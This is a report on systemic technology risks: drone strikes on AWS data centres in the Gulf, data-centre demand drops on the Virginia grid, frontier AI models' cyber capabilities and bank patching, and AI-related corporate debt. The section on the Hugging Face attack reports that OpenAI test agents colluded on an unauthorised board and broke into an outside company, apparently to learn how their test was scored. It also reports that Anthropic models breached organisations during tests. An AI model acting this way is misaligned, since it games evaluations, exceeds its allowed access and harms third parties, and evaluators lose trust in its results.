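At about 4:30 on that Sunday afternoon, something hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the UAE. AWS first said, in a notice quoted by 404 Media, that unspecified "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. The fire department shut off both the building's main power supply and its backup generators. Iran was firing missiles and drones at the Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. Late on Monday, AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE.

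AWS said that a drone struck "in close proximity" to its site in Bahrain, in a statement reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). The strike damaged the site's infrastructure, and The Stack reported that the site went offline. Many headlines counted it as a third hit, though AWS did not report a direct hit there.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS declined to comment. A US Air Force contractor said the government keeps its more sensitive work in US-only facilities, but that contractors' data and non-operational data may have been affected. The Guards' explanation covers only the Bahrain site, which the drone missed, and not the two UAE sites that took direct hits.

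### Why two zones were too many to lose

AWS divides its UAE cloud region into three availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and network connections. A fire or power cut should therefore stop only one zone, and customers who keep copies of their programs and data in the others can carry on.

On 1 March, drones disabled two of the zones. These failures were not independent, because an attacker who can reach one zone can probably reach the next. If each zone failed independently on 1% of days, two or more would fail together on about 1 day in 3,400, or once in nine years.

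Suppose a company needs 200 servers and rents 100 in each of the three zones. It can lose one zone and still have the 200 it needs. If it loses two, it has only half of what it needs and has to compete with every other customer in the same position for spare machines in the last zone.

Some databases keep a copy in each zone and accept a change only when at least two copies confirm it, which prevents copies that have lost contact with each other from recording conflicting changes. If only one zone is left, such a database stops accepting changes even though its remaining copy is intact. AWS said that the third UAE zone was operating normally, but that some services there were affected because they depended on the other two.

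Putting the zones further apart would make them harder to attack together but less useful as live backups. AWS keeps the zones of a region within about 100 kilometres of each other. A signal can travel that distance through optical fibre and back in about a thousandth of a second, so a bank's database can wait for a copy in a second zone to confirm a payment before completing it. If that copy were 5,000 kilometres away, each confirmation would take at least 50 times as long.

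A distant copy that lags slightly behind would still have saved most of the data. But TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers have to arrange such copies themselves. They also cost more, and a bank may not be allowed to make one if the law requires it to keep customer data in the country.

### Banks, payments and stranded passengers

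By 3 March, w.media had counted at least 25 AWS services down and 34 working poorly. Tom's Hardware lists customers that reported disruption, including the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake and several large UAE banks.

The evidence about the banks is weaker than such lists suggest. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* reports that Emirates NBD, Emirates Islamic, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank had intermittent trouble with digital services, but that it was unclear whether the damage at AWS was the cause. Reuters later cited one person familiar with the situation as saying that the AWS outages had affected some banking operations. This makes a link likely for some banks but does not establish one for any of the four.

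Other early reports went further. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* attributed the two-day closure of the UAE stock market to technical outages. It also said that the AWS disruptions had affected flight services, stranding tens of thousands of passengers in Dubai and Kuwait.

The war itself could explain both. Airlines avoid flying through missile fire even when their booking systems work, and a country under attack has reasons to close its stock exchange even if all its computers are running. If the war separately disrupted the airports, the exchange and the data centres, these were common-cause failures that looked like a cascade from the data centres. The timing can't distinguish between the two explanations, because all three were disrupted within the same few days. Showing a cascade would require knowing which airline or bank systems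 ran in the damaged zones and whether they stopped when those zones did.

### From an outage to permanent loss

After the first strikes, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. Most customers in Bahrain had done so by April, when disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). The weeks between the two disruptions protected these customers more than the region's separate zones did, because they had time to copy their data to somewhere safe.

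On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region or only in the UAE zone where the fire had started on 1 March. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. One of these had been operating normally in early March. AWS promised further news on Bahrain in early 2027.

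Whether another supplier can help therefore depends on what the customer has lost. A company that loses only computing power can rent more elsewhere, as most AWS customers did, but one that loses the only copy of its records can't buy a replacement. None of the reports names a bank that lost customer records. Such a loss would be much more serious than an app that stops working for a few days.

The Gulf is also likely to hold more of the world's computing. Microsoft has said it will invest $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, partly through a partnership with the Emirati AI firm G42, according to NDTV. Markovic thinks further attacks on the AWS sites in the region are likely.

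### Three voltage dips in northern Virginia

In the Gulf, backups failed because one attack reached several of them. In Virginia the backups worked, and this caused the trouble.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects power lines from surges, failed and short-circuited a 230-kilovolt line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, investigated what followed. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* does not name the location, but PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, says the event happened in the territory of the utility Dominion Energy.

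The line's protective equipment cut the power within a fraction of a second, as it should. It then switched the line back on to see whether the fault had gone. Utilities do this because many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as when a branch touches a wire and falls away. But this fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, and each time the voltage nearby dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

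During such a dip, data centres switch instantly to batteries, which can run the computers until a diesel generator starts. If the grid recovers at once, the computers usually go straight back to grid power. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries, and staff typically have to reconnect these sites to the grid by hand.

Some of the data centres also had controls that counted the dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, such a control moves the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnects it. NERC's slide deck *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls this rule "3 strikes you're out". On 10 July, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres, and the utility's equipment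 disconnected none of it.

The counting rule makes sense for a single site, because repeated dips may be the start of a long blackout. Switching the line back on also makes sense for the utility. The harm came from combining two reasonable rules, as it did with the selling program and the fast traders in the flash crash. If the utility's equipment had waited another 45 seconds before the attempt that caused the third dip, that dip would have fallen outside the one-minute window.

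This was a common-cause failure, because one faulty line produced the dips and many sites had a similar rule for responding to them. Different batteries would not necessarily have helped, since NERC notes that operators can add the counting rule both to large central battery systems and to small ones mounted on the server racks. In the POWER Magazine commentary *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for AWS data centres, puts much of the blame on companies that copied standard designs from one campus to the next. He describes the result as thousands of near-identical protective devices with no coordination between them.

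### Why a grid can suffer from too little demand

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. When a lot of demand disappears, the turbines keep receiving the same steam, gas or water, and the surplus energy makes them spin faster. The grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in North America, rises with them. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or make power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which could turn the surplus into a shortage.

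Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for losing this much demand at once. In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage reached 107% of its nominal level, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC judged that neither rise had threatened the grid's reliability.

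The loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand raised the frequency by 0.047 Hz, or about 0.03 Hz for every 1,000 megawatts. PJM serves about 10,000 megawatts of large data centres and similar sites. If the effect stayed proportional, losing all of them would raise the frequency by roughly 0.3 Hz. The real effect would depend on which power stations were running and how they responded. A single faulty line is also unlikely to disturb every site in PJM's territory. Voltage is probably the more immediate danger, because it can rise sharply in one area where many data centres are close together.

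### A cascade in July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service, and 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid. PJM reports that this loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The first loss was a common-cause failure, like the one in 2024, and it led to the second in a cascade.

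Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 more. This ratio corresponds to R in the earlier arithmetic. If later waves had followed at the same ratio, the total would have approached 4,700 megawatts. PJM reported only two waves, and its overall demand fell by 3,779 megawatts, or nearly 4%. The two waves add up to slightly more than that, perhaps because some demand had already returned. The ratio comes from a single summer morning, and it could be higher on a day when the voltage was already high, or after more data centres with similar settings had opened nearby.

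PJM's operators ordered power stations to produce less and adjusted other equipment to lower the voltage. They brought supply and demand back within the permitted limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC allows. In August, PJM said the event had not significantly affected the grid's reliability. In November, PJM (2026) wrote that the scale and speed of such events posed "serious threats" to the grid. By then it was arguing for new rules, which gave it a reason to stress the danger. Still, the two statements are compatible, since operators can manage one event safely and have good reason to worry about a larger one.

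The computers were probably never at risk. Savalia explains that during such a transfer a data centre keeps working without dropping a transaction, and its records show the transfer as a success. Its owner therefore has little reason to change the settings, even though everyone else on the grid bears the risk.

### From advice to rules

When NERC published its review in January 2025, its standards did not apply to data centres, which were ordinary customers. In September 2025 it issued an alert urging grid companies to study the risk. After the companies replied, NERC looked at 33,282 megawatts of data-centre demand and found that their models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

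On 4 May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level for only the third time, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. NERC had seen large sites drop their demand or make it swing up and down within seconds, which left operators "little or no room for real-time responses", in the words of its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

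The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions. It says grid companies should, among other things, find out how each site's backup power is set up, record what happens there during faults and, where possible, test new sites by raising and lowering the voltage by 10%. NERC also wants planners to ask whether a site trains AI models, answers users' requests, mines cryptocurrency or does ordinary computing. Training often uses thousands of chips that work and pause at the same time, so a site's demand can swing sharply even in normal operation. Grid companies had to report what they were doing, but the actions were not binding and there was no penalty for taking none of them.

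On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest of the Virginia events, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year, along with rules for deciding which data centres must register with NERC. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* calls the order the first step towards making data centres directly accountable for the grid's reliability.

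The first standards will leave out the most obvious remedy, a requirement to "ride through" brief disturbances by staying connected to the grid. A PJM manager said in August that he expected NERC to add this in 2027. Texas has had such a rule since 1 August 2026. PJM has proposed one that would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more from 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply. PJM believes the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event.

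NERC's standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more that are connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). By early December, NERC and PJM had each submitted proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

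A threshold based on the size of each site could miss part of the risk. Ten 40-megawatt sites with the same counting rule could together take 400 megawatts off the grid, though each would be too small for the rules to cover. NERC's draft registration criteria in the spring had started at 20 megawatts.

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect the technical limits of data-centre equipment and should not single out one industry. The first point has some merit. Savalia, who supports ride-through, concedes that it lets a disturbance reach further into the building and that some existing sites lack the equipment for it. He also wants utilities to publish how their lines switch back on after a fault, so that engineers can set equipment to distinguish a routine sequence from the start of a blackout.

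The second point is weaker, because other industries have faced similar demands. Many solar and wind farms used to disconnect during minor disturbances. They too started with voluntary guidelines, and mandatory standards followed.

Ride-through rules will not keep every site connected during a severe fault, so operators also need to control how sites reconnect. If 1,260 megawatts of demand came back all at once, power stations that had just reduced their output would be producing too little.

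## Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the banks

The drones in the Gulf and the faulty lines in Virginia affected data centres close together, but a flaw in widely used software can affect firms all over the world at once. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding such flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Officials soon began to treat such models as a risk to the whole financial system. Nobody has reported a financial cascade caused by an AI-enabled attack, and hurried repairs, rather than an attack, may have caused the trouble at American banks in November 2026.

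Mythos is a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. It matters for systemic risk because banks get much of their software from the same suppliers and public libraries. If ten banks use a program with the same security flaw, an attacker who finds it may be able to break into all ten, which would be a common-cause failure.

The model shortens the time until somebody finds an existing flaw. Suppose human experts have a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in any year. If AI lets them do 100 years' worth of searching in one year, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The banks still have to write or obtain a repair, test it and install it on every machine, and AI has not sped up those steps nearly as much.

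### The official response, April to July 2026

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a copy of a CNBC article, lists JPMorgan Chase, Amazon, Apple and Google among them. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and added more than 150 organisations in June.

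Anthropic said the model could find flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". City AM's *Wall Street chiefs summoned over ‘nightmare’ Anthropic cyber threat* reports that it had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one more than 25 years old. By 22 May, Anthropic claimed 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. The number of real flaws was probably smaller.

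In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting, where officials urged them to strengthen their defences. City AM lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those present. In May, the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in a joint statement that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human practitioner, faster and at lower cost (Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

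*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent's concern came partly from banks' warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Fedwire, the Fed's network for large payments, moved over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 trillion per working day. Private networks don't have the capacity to replace it. A Fedwire outage would stop payments between banks through no fault of their own, and creditors might misread the missing payments.

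Yet the Fed had no access to Mythos for at least three months after the April meeting. Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told the Senate on 15 July that he was still asking for it. He also wanted access to other advanced models, for the Fed and other institutions. It isn't clear how much the lack of access delayed the Fed's repairs, since people can also look for flaws with weaker tools.

Even organisations with access could lose it suddenly. In June, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5, an updated version, to comply with a federal export control order. The government let Anthropic restore access for selected partners and later lifted the controls entirely. A bank that relied on the model for its repair programme would have had to find a substitute or wait.

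By mid-July the Trump administration had announced a bank cybersecurity hub called Gold Eagle, where banks can report software flaws. If one bank finds a flaw in a program that others also use, reporting it could help them all. But *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer's warning that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. The reporting bank would bear that risk while its competitors shared the benefit, so each bank has a reason not to report. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

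### Ten attempts on a simulated network

Much of the early evidence about attacks came from tests. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the model try to take over a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

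Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the rate is 30% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

But an attacker on a real network may not get ten tries. The institute's test range had no staff defending it, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. At a bank, the first failed attempt might lead the security team to block the second. The test therefore measured whether a model could carry out a long attack, but not whether it could do so undetected.

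Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July. Bailey (2026) wrote that success in simulations did not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets. He added that the best models still struggled to work persistently and covertly and could be costly to run at scale, and that their makers restricted access to the most powerful versions. He did not expect these limits to last.

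### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, starting two days after Bailey's letter, OpenAI agents that had been taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

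METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Danielsson counted two models, which is consistent with these figures because one model can run as many agents at once. Danielsson wrote that the agents were after the test's answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

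We cannot tell from the number of agents involved how the attack spread. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. The agents may have joined because they had the same training and the same task, which would make this a common-cause failure, or the messages may have drawn them in one after another, as in a cascade. We could find out by comparing agents that had read about the attack with similar agents that had not. The answer matters for prevention because cutting off the messages would stop a cascade but not a tendency that every agent already had.

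Anthropic had similar incidents on a smaller scale. Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, and a harmful software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) treats these incidents as a warning to the financial industry. A package that many banks installed could carry an attack into all of them.

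These incidents give less reason to take comfort, as Bailey did, from the gap between simulations and real targets. But they aren't evidence of what would happen at a large bank, which probably watches its network more closely than most companies do. Bailey was also mainly worried about criminals getting hold of these models, whereas in the Hugging Face attack nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company.

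### Bailey's warning to the G20

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In a letter that the Financial Stability Board (2026) published on 31 August, he told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that the most immediate concern about frontier AI was its effect on cyber risk. He asked governments to support the safe release of the models. In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, he also asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

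Disruption at several banks at once is harder to plan for because a bank's usual plans rely on outside help, such as specialists who can rebuild its computers. If each rebuild took 50 specialists one week and the country had only 100, a single bank would be running again after a week, but the last of ten banks would wait five weeks. Few businesses could go that long without paying their staff or suppliers.

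The letter also stresses the ability to restore systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no software, not even an operating system. This is slow and requires a clean copy of the bank's data, but it avoids restarting a computer that an attacker still controls. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) compares the letter with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on hard drives and restoring the systems could take years. Customers who no longer trusted their recorded balances might then rush to withdraw their money.

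A guarantee like the one at Silicon Valley Bank would help less here, because an insurer can't pay quickly if nobody knows how much each customer had. Central bank lending would not solve this problem either, since the affected bank would be missing records rather than cash.

Besides cyber risk, Bailey pointed to rising leverage in share and bond markets and to high valuations, including those of AI companies. According to a summary by the legal site Regulation Tomorrow (2026), he warned that a large shock, or several together, could trigger many of these weaknesses at once. This fits Danielsson's argument that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock. For example, a two-day outage at a payment company could force asset sales if it stopped heavily indebted funds from meeting their lenders' demands.

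The letter had no legal force, because the FSB can't impose rules on banks or AI companies. Martin noted on 1 September that suppliers were issuing more patches (software updates that repair flaws), but that nobody had yet observed the widespread attacks through newly disclosed flaws that the letter had anticipated.

### The patching dilemma

A firm that repairs its software slowly gives attackers more time, but one that hurries may install a patch that breaks something, as CrowdStrike's customers found with a faulty update. Bailey wrote in July that a much larger flow of software flaws could create systemic risk even without an attack, because rushed changes could cause errors and outages across connected systems.

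Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security company Qualys, cited in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). If each repair had the same small chance of causing an outage, such outages would also become nearly 20 times as common. The increase should be smaller in practice because suppliers put many repairs into one update, but less testing would raise it.

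Made-up numbers can illustrate the trade-off for a single bank. Suppose a break-in costs 100 and an outage costs 5. An untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and five days of testing cut this to 0.2%. The expected cost of outages is then 0.1 without testing and 0.01 with it. But if attackers have a 0.1% chance of breaking in on each day of testing, the delay adds 0.5 to the expected cost, so the bank should install the patch at once. If the daily chance is only 0.01%, the delay adds 0.05 and testing is the better choice.

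Most flaws probably belong in the second group. In the Khaleej Times article, Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counts about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers are known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. But banks don't know in advance which flaws attackers will use. Publishing a patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, and AI may help them exploit it before everyone has installed the patch.

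Banks usually begin by fixing the flaws that experts rate as most severe. But firms told the FCA that frontier models can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the FCA's review. A hundred minor flaws form 4,950 possible pairs. Staff can't check them all by hand, so a low rating is no longer a good reason to leave a flaw for later.

A bank's own calculation also leaves out the effect on everyone else. If ten banks install the same untested patch on the same evening, there is a 2% chance that all ten go down together. They could instead let one bank go first and wait a day to see whether the patch works. The other nine would avoid a 2% chance of an outage but accept a 0.1% chance of a break-in, which would cost 20 times as much as an outage. With these numbers, the expected losses are equal. Waiting is better if attacks are less likely,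 and better still if ten simultaneous outages do more than ten times the harm of one. But no bank has much reason to volunteer to go first, so someone would have to persuade one.

### The bank outages of November 2026

On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble logging in and moving money. People also reported problems at Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Capital One and U.S. Bank. JPMorgan blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" and said it had no evidence of a cyberattack, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages?* (2026). JPMorgan added that banks on the other side of its transactions might have been affected too.

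U.S. Bank said that its own systems were not directly affected but that some payments to and from other banks through Zelle, a money transfer service, could be late (Radar Online's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026)). The disruption at U.S. Bank therefore looks like a small cascade along the payment links between banks. What happened at the other banks is less clear.

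Many people have blamed AI-driven patching. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked badly installed patches to both the bank outages and a failure at the National Security Agency (NSA). It also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, later gave this explanation in public (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

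This is fairly good evidence that patching contributed to at least one outage, but it doesn't show what happened at JPMorgan, whose public statement mentions a bug and not a patch. Jonathan Gould, who heads the federal agency that supervises national banks, called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident". It is also more comfortable for banks and officials to describe an outage as a side effect of better security than as bad luck or poor maintenance.

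Some commentators grouped the bank outages with two others from the previous week. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November, and on 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for nearly five hours. Microsoft's president ruled out AI and a cyberattack, and said a four-month-old update had interacted badly with a newer one and a change in network traffic. The aviation agency said its outage was caused by excessive traffic on an old network. A rush of patches could make outages more frequent at many organisations, but it would explain why they happened in the same week only if the organisations had installed the same patch, and nobody has shown that they did.

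If patches did cause the bank outages, no AI system failed in the usual sense. AI found flaws, people decided how to repair them, and some repairs went wrong. The AI tools might be partly at fault if they exaggerated the danger or recommended a change without showing what else depended on the software, but Forlini notes that the information these tools gave staff is not public.

The disruption did not become a financial cascade. JPMorgan's shares fell only about 0.15% overnight. Officials from the Treasury and the banking regulator called banks within minutes, and a person familiar with the calls told Khaleej Times that the officials asked banks to reassure customers. Some customers reportedly withdrew cash, but there were no reports of a run. JPMorgan later said that attackers had targeted some of its outside suppliers, but that this was unrelated to the outage (Phillips (2026), in *Bessent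 Downplays Bank Outage Fears*).

### What defenders gain, and how banks are preparing

The same models can help defenders more than attackers. Before releasing software, a company can have an AI model search its private source code for flaws, and outsiders usually lack that code. One good repair to shared software also protects everyone who installs it. Bailey wrote in July that people seemed to have used these models mostly for defence so far. He expected the balance between attack and defence to depend on how fast firms improve their repairs, which side benefits more from new abilities, and how soon criminals get access to the models.

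Defenders had a head start in 2026 because Anthropic gave them Mythos first. This advantage will shrink as other developers catch up, especially if they publish models that anyone can download and run without safeguards. A small bank that never had early access would then face attacks that use these models, without having improved how it repairs its software.

Experts disagree about how long the surge in patches will last. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects it to peak and then decline as firms fix the underlying problems. Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, expects the work to take a couple of years, according to Townhall's *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (2026). Bailey wants firms to plan for permanently faster patching. Steinhauer and Krebs may be right if the number of old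 flaws is limited, but better models could keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, and new software adds more. Since nobody knows how many flaws remain, Bailey's assumption is safer for a bank deciding whether to hire permanent staff.

Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had exposed, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. Mills (2026) reports in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that large banks have also planned for the aftermath of a major attack, including how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating. In late October, the banks said they had seen no evidence of a hack affecting customers' money. JPMorgan and others have also begun to block AI agents that log in with customers' passwords, a separate problem from attacks on the banks' software.

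The Bank of England plans to give more weight to simultaneous failures when it tests how the financial system would cope with a cyberattack. It is also considering a "stand-in facility" that would provide a minimum level of service while a bank rebuilt its systems. To be useful, the facility would have to run on software without the flaw that had disabled the bank and be able to serve several banks at once.

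These tests should include shutdowns that suppliers choose to make. The industry group UK Finance points out that a supplier might switch off a shared service as a precaution, which could disrupt many firms at once. A supplier might have good reason to do this if it learned of a serious flaw it couldn't yet repair, but its customers would lose the service just as they would in an attack.

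## The debt behind the AI investment boom

Banks could also lose money on AI without any attack or software fault. Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and if customers want less AI than these companies expected, some will be unable to repay their loans.

Lenders could also lose money if AI succeeds. If it quickly takes business from software companies and jobs from office workers, those companies and workers may default on their own debts.

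In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Federal Reserve closely examined how companies pay for data centres for the first time. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of new borrowing by financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6% in 2023.

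### How investment comes back as revenue

Large cloud companies and the makers of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, help fund the boom by investing in smaller AI companies, which spend the money on chips or computing power from the same investors. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who warned about AI agents moving deposits, calls this "circular financing". He put these investments at more than $100 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

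Suppose an AI developer receives $30 from its customers and $70 from selling shares to a cloud company. It spends all $100 on computing power from that cloud company. The cloud company reports $100 in revenue, but only $30 of it came from people who wanted to use AI, and the other $70 is the money it invested in the developer.

If providing the computing power costs 60, the cloud company reports a profit of 40. Yet its cash falls by 30, because it receives 100 but pays 60 in costs and 70 for the shares. The accounting can be legitimate, since the company now owns shares that cost 70. But the profit will last only if those shares turn out to be worth what the company paid.

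A chip maker can be part of the same circle. If the cloud company spends 50 on chips, the three companies report combined revenue of 180, although customers paid only 30. Some double counting is normal, as when a miller and a baker both count the value of the same flour. But a baker's sales normally cover the cost of the flour, while the customers' 30 covers less than a third of the developer's cloud bill.

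The arrangement may work out well. If customers pay the developer 100 the following year, it can pay its own bill, and the investment will have covered the shortfall while sales were low. If customers still pay 30 and the cloud company stops investing, the cloud company's revenue from the developer falls from 100 to 30, even if the developer loses no customers. The cloud company's shares in the developer would probably also lose much of their value.

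To tell which outcome is more likely, an outsider needs to know how much of a developer's spending its customers pay for. Private companies can keep this secret, but those that sell shares to the public must publish accounts. Anthropic was due to go public on 19 November.

Barr said the investments are a small part of the large companies' balance sheets but "critical for the smaller firms receiving the investments". The damage would therefore probably begin with the smaller firms. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Fed thinks the largest companies might absorb the losses and so protect everyone else. The Fed also warned that these companies' exposure to a downturn could be "substantially larger" than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

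### Debts, leases and guarantees

The Fed examined Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Besides their debts, these companies have made large commitments that do not yet count as debt.

| Obligation | Approximate amount | When the company pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt on the balance sheet | $800 billion | On fixed dates |
| Leases that have not started | $1 trillion | Once the building or equipment is ready |
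| Take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | More than $2 trillion | Contracts: on schedule, even if the company no longer needs the goods. Guarantees: only if a specified event happens, such as a tenant's default |

Barr expected the debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) says it had already passed that amount by the middle of the year. Schroeder counts the debt as part of a $3 trillion total, but Barr used that figure for the other obligations alone.

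Most of the $3 trillion will pay for buildings, chips and electricity that the companies expect to use, and none of it is a loss. In its newsletter, *How to Read an AI Headline*, the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the figure from the seven companies' filings and found that guarantees for other companies made up only about 4%, or roughly $120 billion. Nvidia's largest guarantee, for a data-centre campus in Ohio, could cost it up to $105 billion, but only if the tenant became insolvent or failed to pay. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and then shrinks over 20 years.

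The Fed also did not discount the $3 trillion in promised payments to their value today. A company that owes $1 trillion in rent, spread evenly over 20 years, could cover all the payments by setting aside about $620 billion now at 5% interest. Adding the undiscounted promises to the debt therefore overstates the total.

But the promises become most expensive when AI falls short of expectations. A company that has agreed to rent ten data centres but needs only six must still pay for all ten. Nvidia would have to honour its guarantee if a tenant ran out of money, and Nvidia would probably be selling fewer chips at the same time. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a company is most likely to owe money when it is least able to pay.

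The promises also help other companies borrow. Mondaq's *Power, Capital, Geopolitics And Regulation* gives the example of Hyperion, a $27 billion data-centre venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Under terms that Meta published in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta rents the campus. Meta can leave after a few years, but it has guaranteed part of the property's value. The venture's lenders rely on Meta's rent and guarantee.

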